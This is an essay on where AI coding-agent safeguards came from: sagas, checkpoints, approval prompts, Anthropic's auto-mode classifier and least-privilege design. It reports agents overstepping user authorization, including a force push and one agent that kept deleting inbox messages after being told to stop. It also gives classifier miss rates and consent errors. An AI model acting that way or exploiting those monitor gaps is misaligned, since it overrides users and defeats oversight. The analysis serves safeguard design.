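A database transaction is a group of changes that must either all happen or not happen at all. To move $100 between two accounts, a bank's database subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the database can read the old balance from a log and restore it. This method is close to Interlisp's list of old contents, though engineers in either field could easily have thought of it independently.

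A database transaction normally locks the records it uses, so one that runs for hours keeps others who need those records waiting. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. In *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, Sookocheff describes the saga as primarily a performance optimization. But a saga also needs a way to recover, because it can fail after some of its transactions have already taken permanent effect.

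The solution was to pair each step $T_i$ with a compensating transaction $C_i$, in the notation of DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*. The system then guarantees one of two histories:

$$T_1,\,T_2,\,\ldots,\,T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1,\,\ldots,\,T_j,\;C_j,\,\ldots,\,C_1$$

Either all $n$ steps succeed, or the job stops after step $j$ and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

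Suppose a travel company sells a package for $700. It books a $400 flight on its own account with the airline and reserves a $300 hotel room. It then charges the customer's card, but the bank declines the charge.

| Order | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight ($T_1$) | The airline issues a ticket and bills the company $400 |
| 2 | Book the hotel ($T_2$) | The hotel reserves a room, with free cancellation |
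| 3 | Charge the card ($T_3$) | The bank declines, and no money moves |
| 4 | Cancel the hotel ($C_2$) | The room goes back on sale at no cost |
| 5 | Cancel the flight ($C_1$) | The airline refunds $350 and keeps a $50 fee |

The failed payment needs no compensation because each step is itself a transaction, so a failed step leaves nothing behind. Canceling the flight, however, still leaves the company $50 worse off than if it had never started, and no further action in the saga will recover the money. Other people may be worse off too. They can see the effects of each step as soon as it completes, so someone who wanted the last seat on that plane may have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere before the cancellation, which does nothing to help them.

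Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the second step had added a suitcase to the flight booking, the company would have to remove the suitcase before cancelling the booking. The order of the forward steps also matters. If the company had charged the card first, the job would have failed before there was anything to cancel. *Revisable by Design* similarly advises agent developers to arrange work so that irreversible steps come late.

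Garcia-Molina and Salem had a single database in mind. Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* describes how the idea came back with microservices, where a company splits its software into many small services, each with its own database. No single transaction can cover them all, so compensation is often the best available option. An agent that calls an airline, a hotel and a bank is in much the same position. But somebody has to write the compensating action for every step in advance, and while a travel company can do that for its three steps, nobody has done it for every command a coding agent can run.

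### Undo for whole systems

Undo reached the people who run servers much later than it reached writers and programmers. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, described it as "virtually unheard of" in operators' work, although studies blamed operator error for roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages. They said they wanted to give operators a system-wide version of the undo that everyone already had in word processors, so the evidence for where the idea came from is their own statement.

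One of Brown and Patterson's examples is an administrator who sets up a spam filter incorrectly. If it discards good mail from Monday until she notices on Wednesday, she could restore Monday's backup, but she would lose everything that arrived or changed since. Brown and Patterson called their alternative rewind, repair and replay. The system returns to its Monday state, the administrator fixes the filter, and the system reruns two days of recorded deliveries and user requests with the corrected filter.

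The rewind restores a complete copy of the stored data, including the operating system. Brown and Patterson chose this over reversing individual changes because it doesn't require knowing what went wrong and leaves no corrupted data behind. For the replay, a program between the users and the mail server records what each user asked for rather than the results, because copying the old results back would overwrite the repair. A deletion, for example, is recorded as an instruction to delete a particular message, which the repaired server can carry out again. The same code handles requests in normal operation and during replay, so any bugs in it are likely to show up before an emergency. The prototype slowed the mail server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of these records.

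Replay can contradict what users have already seen. For example, the repaired filter might remove a message that a user read on Tuesday. The system checks for such cases and runs a compensating action designed for e-mail, much as a saga would. Brown and Patterson accepted, and even wanted, inconsistencies that nobody had observed, because these were the effects of the repair. Their earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, had noted that it was hard to tell which changes a system can recover from.

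An agent doing an operator's job can make the same mistakes as a human operator. Replay is meant to preserve other people's work that would be lost by simply restoring a checkpoint. It requires a record of every request, though, and Brown and Patterson's design suits services such as e-mail, which people reach through a narrow, standard protocol.

### What shipped agents save

Programmers also had version control. In Git, a commit records the state of a project's files, and a developer can return to any earlier commit. Git stores identical content only once, so frequent snapshots of a project that changes little take up less space than full copies would. A developer who wants to give an agent a rewind button can use Git, which is probably already on the user's machine. The agent's snapshots usually go in a separate "shadow" repository so that they don't clutter the project's own history.

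Documentation from Anthropic and Cursor, together with Google's *Checkpointing* and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, shows how four coding agents save and restore their work.

| Agent | What it saves, and when | Underlying tool | What a restore leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools change, and the conversation, at each user prompt | Its own copies of files | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, remote systems |
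| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the tool call about to run, when the user approves a file-changing tool | Shadow Git repository | Anything outside the project |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to code, at each prompt that leads to some | Local snapshots separate from Git | The user's own edits |
| Replit Agent | Project files, conversation, the agent's memory and the database, at milestones in the work | Git commits and database branches | The production database, and the development database unless the user selects it |

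Gemini CLI and Replit Agent both run Git itself, which is about the strongest evidence possible that their safeguards came from it. Several other agents also run Git. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes a shadow Git repository for each chat session, and Kilo keeps its snapshots in a dedicated Git repository outside the project.

Claude Code and Cursor have their own mechanisms, and neither company's documentation names a precedent. Both companies compare the feature with version control and tell users to rely on Git for permanent history. Replit compares its checkpoints to save points in a video game, probably to help readers understand them rather than to explain where the engineers got the idea. None of the four descriptions mentions an impact measure, a learned estimate of reversibility or a learned reset policy.

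Which changes an agent's checkpoints leave out often depends on the tool that made them. If Claude Code edits `notes.txt` with its editing tool, the user can rewind the edit. If it runs `rm notes.txt` in the shell, rewinding can't restore the file. Subagents, copies of the model that handle part of a task, use the same editing tools, but the main session usually doesn't capture their edits. Claude Code also skips files that are links to other files. It keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last one. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both, so they can keep the code while removing the steps that produced it from the conversation.

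Gemini CLI saves the whole project, so a restore also reverses any changes that shell commands or the user made to project files since the snapshot. After a restore, Gemini CLI offers the original tool call again, and the user can run it, alter it or ignore it. This resembles the list of pending actions in the 1984 model, although Google doesn't connect the two in its description. The feature is off by default.

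Replit Agent's rollback goes furthest beyond files, because it also restores the database and the agent's memory. Soto (2025) explains the database part in *Replit App History*, an article published by Neon, which supplies the database. Neon can create a branch of a database as it stood at a given moment. The branch shares the existing data and stores only later changes separately, so creating one is quick. To preview a checkpoint, Replit creates a Neon branch from that time, loads the matching Git commit and resets the agent's memory to what it held then. If the user confirms the rollback, the branch replaces the current database. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history for this. Git and database branching already existed as general tools, so Replit's contribution was to combine them and include the agent's memory.

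Soto argues for the feature because restoring the code alone may not bring back a working application, for instance if the database layout has changed. Yet Replit currently restores only the code by default, presumably to protect data entered since the checkpoint. Without replay, the user has to give up either the new data or the consistency between code and database, which is the same choice the mail administrator faced.

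Cursor's checkpoint feature does not account for everything the program around the agent may do. Razumovskiy reported on the company's forum, in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, that all his uncommitted changes had disappeared during an agent session. A member of Cursor's team replied that checkpoints do not use those Git commands, and that an internal operation had apparently run them without asking. The changes were probably recoverable through Git, because `git stash` sets work aside without deleting it. According to a reply in another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, cloud sessions have no restore button, by design.

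Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system. Cognition chose virtual machines to isolate untrusted work, and also wanted to be able to copy them and roll them back. Amazon's cloud service took too long to save a snapshot, so Cognition built its own system. Restoring a snapshot of the entire machine would undo damage from shell commands inside it, which Claude Code's file copies can't do. It would not bring back a branch the agent had deleted from a shared server.

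Nous Research's Hermes Agent can save a snapshot before a destructive operation, using a Git store that all of the user's projects share. The company's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that the feature is optional because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up a good deal of space over time. Checkpoints can still be worth having even if they are rarely used, since they matter only when something has gone wrong. But if they are off by default, a user who has never needed one will probably not have one when something does go wrong.

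### Research systems that name their source

The origin of a safeguard in a shipped product must often be inferred from how it works. Researchers who want agents to recover from mistakes outside the file system tend to say where their ideas came from, mostly databases. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng at Stanford (2025), applies the saga to a job shared among several agents. In miclchen's summary, it adds persistent memory and separate agents that validate the work. It gives up some of the guarantees of an ordinary database. In particular, agents working at the same time may get a different result than if they had taken turns.

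miclchen describes SagaLLM as compensating for the step that failed as well as for the steps before it. In the original saga, a failed step has no effect, so there is nothing to compensate for. Tool calls carry no such assurance. If an agent asks an airline's website to book a seat and the connection drops, the agent may see an error even though the airline has issued a ticket. Whoever adapts the saga to agents has to allow for failures of this kind.

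STRATUS, from IBM Research and the University of Illinois (2025), repairs faults in cloud services using transactions. After each transaction, it judges whether the system is in a better state than before, and rolls back if it isn't. For example, if 5 percent of requests were failing and restarting a component raised that to 8 percent, STRATUS would reverse the restart and try something else. It rejects irreversible destructive actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. The agent must then find a reversible alternative or pass the problem to a person. According to miclchen, STRATUS did significantly better than agents without transactions on cloud-repair benchmarks.

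STRATUS compares the state after an action with the state before it, which resembles an impact measure with a baseline. But STRATUS checks whether the system has got better or worse, whereas an impact measure would penalize either change if it closed off enough options. STRATUS also uses the result to trigger a rollback, rather than as part of a reward that the model learns from. Its designers placed the idea in database research, but noted that it was still unclear which transactional methods would carry over to agents.

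*Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their instructions while an agent is working. It sorts the agent's actions into four classes and says that this classification mirrors the saga pattern. An idempotent action, as the paper uses the term, only reads information, so there is nothing to undo. A reversible action has an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent created. A compensable action has no exact inverse but can be compensated for, as when the agent buys a ticket that it can cancel for a fee. An irreversible action cannot be undone or compensated for at an acceptable cost.

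When new instructions arrive, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them and goes back to just before it. Suppose an agent has searched for and booked a flight, then a hotel, and e-mailed the itinerary to the traveler, who now asks for a hotel nearer the station. The hotel booking is the earliest conflict, so the agent cancels it, sends a correction to the itinerary, and resumes from just before that booking. If it had started over, it would also have canceled the flight and paid the $50 fee. The paper proves that this stopping point minimizes compensation costs and abandoned work, assuming that going further back never reduces either.

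The published algorithm borrows only partly from sagas. A saga compensates in reverse order, but the algorithm works forward from the earliest conflict, so it would cancel the hotel before correcting the e-mail. The order makes no difference in this example, but it would with the suitcase and the flight booking.

In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method matched the quality of a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tasks were planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report, each with 12 to 15 steps. All the tools were simulated, and the researchers had labeled each one by how reversible it was. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can save if it already knows which actions it can undo, but commands in a real shell don't have such labels.

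*Revisable by Design* also contains an idea very close to relative reachability. It argues that irreversible actions permanently reduce the set of outcomes an agent can still reach, and that better planning cannot restore the lost outcomes. Yet its discussion of related work covers agent designs, human oversight, the software that runs models and the repair of plans, but not impact measures. The concept looks independently invented, and the method comes from databases.

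*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites both research on undo in interactive programs and Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas as forerunners of TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. The user specifies what should change and what must stay as it is. If the task is to postpone a meeting by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but a flight already paid for should not. A separate model checks the screen to see whether the agent complied. TaskVM also marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, so that it doesn't offer an undo that the application can't perform.

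The list of things to leave alone does the same job as the `dont-disturb` rules that Weld and Etzioni gave their planner in 1994, but Yang and colleagues do not include AI safety work on side effects among the four research traditions they say they draw on. They compared TaskVM with a conversational interface in a study of 37 people, using recordings so that the agent's performance was identical in both. Participants felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM and trusted it more. These results are evidence about how people perceive the interface, since nobody in that comparison was recovering from a live mistake.

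Another option is to delay an action so that there is nothing to undo. miclchen notes that Gmail's "undo send" works for 30 seconds, and proposes extending this delay to everything an agent does through outside services. E-mails would become drafts, deletions would become moves to the trash, and a person would later approve them in batches. Until then, the agent's picture of the world would be wrong. It might write a second e-mail that refers to one still waiting for approval, which is a smaller version of the inconsistency that Brown and Patterson had to manage after a replay.

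These systems are exceptions in the research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. Ding and colleagues found far more attention to storing and retrieving these records than to correcting or recovering them, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Restoring a project's files doesn't help if the agent has also saved a false belief or a malicious instruction in its memory, where it can affect the next task. They recommend learning from fields including databases, distributed systems and capability security, in which a program can use only what it has explicit permission to use.

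## Where did approval prompts come from?

Undo can't help with irreversible actions, so interface designers also added confirmation dialogs, which were already common when Weld and Etzioni wrote in 1994. Coding agents now show similar approval prompts before they run shell commands, but these rely on people to catch the agent's errors rather than their own.

### Confirming before acting

The psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman helped make user error a problem for designers. Holleis (2009), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes Norman's premise: "If an error is possible, someone will make it". A designer who accepts this will make errors harder to commit, limit their effects, help people notice them and make actions reversible. Butz and Holleis (2010), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion 1*, list error prevention as one of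 Shneiderman's three main principles. Norman's 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* cites an article on Interlisp, one of the earliest systems with undo, so he knew of the system.

Norman preferred undo to confirmation, according to Shortform's *Design Guidelines*, a commercial summary of one of his books. He thought programs should offer undo at every step. If an action can't be undone, the program should ask for several confirmations and show clearly which item it will affect, so that nobody deletes the wrong file. Matuschak, in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, treats the "Are you sure?" dialog as a workaround for an action that the designer should have made undoable. Agent developers apply much the same rule when they let an agent edit files freely but have it ask before sending an e-mail.

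Designers had reason to distrust confirmation dialogs. MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* defines a slip as a failure in carrying out an action and a mistake as an error in planning. A confirmation can catch a slip, because a user who meant to click "Save" may notice the word "Delete". It is less useful against a mistake, because a user who wrongly believes a file is worthless will confirm the deletion.

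Habit can stop a confirmation from catching slips too. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety* describes the capture slip, in which a person performs a familiar sequence of actions instead of the similar one they intended. In the text editor vi, someone who wants to save a file with `:w` may type the more familiar `:wq`, which also quits the editor. In the same way, a user who always clicks "Yes" after "Delete" can learn the two clicks as a single sequence.

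Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 is a well-known case of a failed confirmation dialog. UXmatters (2020) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission criticized the alert software on two points. Drills and real alerts had the same confirmation sequence and wording, so the dialog did little to help employees tell them apart. A single employee could also both issue and confirm a real alert.

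### Change approval and dry runs

Software teams commonly require programmers to propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague must read and approve before anyone merges them. Operations tools often add a dry run, which prints what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, for example, sets up servers and databases from a written description, and it can first list everything it would create, change or destroy. An ordinary "Are you sure?" dialog doesn't involve a second person or list the effects of the action.

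Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Later research found the same problem with code written by agents, and some developers took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Approving an agent's actions adds to the work, because a command's effects may never appear in the code the developer reviews afterwards.

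Claude Code has versions of both practices. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves the plan. This resembles a dry run, except that the model writes the plan, so it may not match what the agent does next. Anthropic lists actions that auto mode blocks by default, including merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving the agent's own pull request, and applying an infrastructure plan that destroys resources. These rules fairly clearly come from software engineering, since they enforce procedures that software teams already had.

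*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports one practitioner's advice that operations teams let an agent act alone on one type of action at a time, once people approve about 95 percent of its requests for that action without modification. Actions that are irreversible or could cause widespread damage always need approval. The practitioner chose the 95 percent threshold by judgment rather than measurement, and an agent could also reach it because its approver had stopped reading the requests.

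### Approval fatigue

Researchers had documented this problem before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier work. Studies found that Android phone users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. Research on browser warnings and security dialogs found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond, and that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

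Agents produce far more requests than a phone does, and the requests are harder to read. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before a study of permission prompts. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in shipped products show only the raw command on a single line.

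Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of approval prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also accept most requests from an agent that usually makes sensible ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from checking each request to watching the work as a whole.

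An experiment is more informative, because the researcher knows which requests people should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action individually. A second had a model review the actions. A third first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

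The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until a prompt appeared. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, about 60 percent of all the overreach it faced, and people had approved 133 of them at the prompt. Given the 20.1-point difference, this implies that around 40 percent of overreach also got past the people who reviewed each action individually.

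The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 per person instead of 18, and still approved more of the overreach, so the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Perhaps people who have written their own rules assume that those rules already cover the dangerous cases. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn developers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

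### When shipped agents ask

Agents have to choose which actions need a prompt. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes settings in current products that range from confirming every action to confirming none. Claude Code covers most of that range. In its Manual mode, the agent can read files but asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Another mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands in the project folder without asking. One mode bypasses permissions, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

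Users can also write rules that allow, deny or force a prompt for particular commands. A rule allowing `npm test` saves the user from approving every test run, while another can require a prompt before every `git push`. But an allowlist matches the text of a command, not its effects. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` allows almost everything, because Python can run any program the agent writes. The `ping` attack on Claude Code likewise used a command that looked too harmless to need approval.

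An agent's developer may not know what a command does when another company supplies the tool. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to such tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the program around the agent, calls them. Since March 2025, a server's developer has been able to attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account, describes the hints' meanings, defaults and possible uses.

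| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user before running it |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
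| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people, sites or services | True | Check its output for hostile instructions |

A calendar shows how the first three differ. Looking up a meeting is read-only. Creating a meeting modifies the calendar but isn't destructive, because it only adds to it. It also isn't idempotent, because an agent that repeats the call after a dropped connection will create a second meeting. Deleting a particular meeting is destructive but idempotent, because deleting it twice has the same effect as deleting it once. The open-world hint concerns the tool's reach. A web search is open-world, while a search of the user's own notes may not be.

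The defaults treat a tool without hints as risky, so a client that follows them will ask before calling it. However, many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation. As of March 2026, no client displayed the hints inside the prompt, where they might have helped a person who saw only a raw command.

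*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) traces the general idea to compilers, programs that translate source code into something a machine can run. In 1988, Lucassen and Gifford described a system that labels each piece of code with the areas of memory it reads and writes, so that the compiler can determine which operations are safe to reorder. The HTTP standard for web requests has long classed some requests as "safe", meaning read-only, and some as "idempotent", a term programmers adopted from mathematics, partly to identify which requests a program can repeat. Programmers also call an update "destructive" when it overwrites existing data.

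The source of "open-world" is less obvious. Logicians and database researchers use the term for the assumption that a fact missing from the records may still be true, which is a different idea. The protocol's account gives no origin for any of the four terms. Kovalenko and Redchych mention Krakovna's work on side effects and the learned reversibility estimate of Grinsztajn and co-authors as research on the same concern, but they say they borrowed their own labels from compilers. None of the four hints covers whether an action can be reversed. A developer could truthfully mark an e-mail tool as non-destructive because sending only adds a message, even though the sender can't take it back.

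A hint is also only as reliable as the developer who wrote it. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. Under the final specification, clients are to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client can decide how much weight to give them. A server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files, so a client that needs a guarantee has to enforce one by other means.

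### Training the model to ask

The prompts described so far come from the program around the model. OpenAI also trained its agents to ask for approval, having already discussed requiring it for some actions in its 2023 white paper. Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. The model was supposed to ask before completing a purchase, sending an e-mail or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse some tasks, such as buying stocks.

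Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces instructions that a security researcher extracted from Operator. The instructions require the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects", which include purchases, deletions and messages. It should not ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. "Side effects" has its programming sense here, rather than the safety-research sense of effects incidental to the task, since a purchase that the user asked for is the task itself.

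OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, including an e-mail to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. This estimate is an upper limit if it counts every confirmation as a mistake avoided, because the user still has to notice that the address or date is wrong.

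On a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May 2025 on a version of Operator based on its o3 model, which asked in 94 percent of such cases and before every financial transaction in the set. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with other tools, followed in July. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an overall rate of 91.0 percent for the agent, compared with 90.8 and 92.1 percent for the two Operator models on that evaluation. OpenAI says the test underestimates the new agent's true rate.

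The overall rate hardly changed across the three models, but ChatGPT agent was nearly perfect on the most serious actions. It requested confirmation before 100 percent of financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. Occasionally skipping confirmation for a calendar entry is probably better than skipping it for a payment, especially if extra prompts make people less attentive.

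Training a model to ask for approval is a weaker safeguard than enforcing a pause in software, because nothing stops the action if the model fails to ask. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. OpenAI added software that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as e-mail, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

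Training a model to ask about one set of tools may also fail to carry over to others. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models to confirm before destructive actions in a simulated office. The models learned to confirm with the tools they had practiced on, but did so much less often in a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools. They seemed to have learned the names of the dangerous tools. Adding hints to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

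### A model in place of the person

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a model approve actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as an optional research preview for Team customers. After the defaults changed in August, Anthropic extended it again, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting prevents it.

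Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, though it suspends very broad ones, such as those allowing any Python command. It then approves most file reads and edits within the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

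The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorized, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

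| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable by reducing interruptions. On 10,000 ordinary calls, the fast filter alone would interrupt the agent about 850 times, and the full pipeline about 40 times. But adding the second stage also raises the number of missed overeager actions from three or four to about nine out of 52, and the number of missed thefts from 18 to 57 out of 1,000.

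The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to accidental damage and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the results may look better than they would on new cases. In AmPermBench, an outside test that Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

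In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried a force push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The classifier identified the force push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

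These errors are hard to fix partly because a command's danger is easier to judge than the user's consent to it. The danger of a force push is largely apparent from the command, so a list of dangerous commands can include it. Whether the user agreed to it depends on what they meant by "clean up", which they may not have thought through. A better estimate of how much damage the command could do would not settle that. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

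The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or, usually, the results of its tool calls. This keeps the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and keeps hostile instructions on a web page from reaching it. However, if the agent cancels a job called `abc123` that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The classifier still did better on the overeager cases without the explanations and tool results.

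Anthropic's current documentation defines consent more strictly. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch that would be overwritten. This closely resembles Norman's advice to show people the specific item they are about to affect. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says otherwise. The documentation gives no new error rates, so it isn't clear how many of the earlier misses the stricter rules would catch.

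### Old problem, new approver

Approval prompts fairly clearly came from existing software practice. Interface designers had asked people to confirm irreversible actions for decades, and software teams had required a second person's approval for risky changes. Usability researchers had also found that people stop reading repeated warnings. The first remedy for this that most agents offered was the allowlist, a standard security tool.

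Using a model to decide whether a vague request covers a particular command is new. Interface designers and operations teams had no program that could do this. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues came close to describing the need for one when they warned that a person might not keep up with an agent's actions, but anyone who watched users click through hundreds of prompts could have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode gives approval fatigue as the reason for building it and doesn't mention the 2016 paper.

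The post lists John Hughes as its writer and ten other people in its acknowledgments, but doesn't describe anyone's background. It does show familiarity with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It lists a model with its own goals as one of four possible causes of dangerous actions, although the classifier is tuned for overeagerness and honest mistakes. It also explains how the classifier complements monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method that alignment researchers study.

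If the designers did come from alignment research, they could plausibly have brought ideas from the field into a shipped safeguard. That would not show that the safeguard descends from impact measures, a small part of alignment research. The classifier follows written rules about force pushes, production databases and unapproved pull requests, many of which an operations engineer could have written. It does not compute distance from a baseline or change the agent's reward.

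## Where did sandboxing and least privilege come from?

A person or classifier reviewing an agent's actions will sometimes approve the wrong one. Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever the reviewer approves. Both ideas come from the problem of letting many people share one computer. The connection to today's agents is unusually direct for sandboxes, because the agents run inside operating-system features that existed before them.

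### Sharing a computer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes computers used at once by many people with different levels of authority. In one example, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The airline might keep those lists from reservation agents so that a police request for one reaches the right level of management.

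Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for making flaws fewer and less severe. One is least privilege, which they apply to users as well as programs. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the eight grew out of five that Saltzer had published a year earlier, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. The principles therefore came from engineering experience rather than a theory of how agents should behave.

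In the 1975 paper, least privilege was meant mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, and secondarily to protect against misuse. Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, a program should have no access until a rule grants it. If the designer forgets a case, the program is refused something it needs, and somebody soon complains. Under the opposite default, the same mistake gives the program access it shouldn't have, which may go unnoticed.

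### The confused deputy

Least privilege doesn't settle what to do with a program that needs authority from two parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the customer named. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

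Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file in the system directory, but some people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The engineers gave the compiler a way to specify whether it was using Tymshare's authority or the customer's, so that a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail. Other programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

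His solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" proving that whoever presents it may use a particular object. Habitat Chronicles (2017) tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for STAT, and the customer would include a ticket for the output file with the request. A customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it. The compiler wouldn't need a list of forbidden names, because the ticket both identifies the file and grants access to it.

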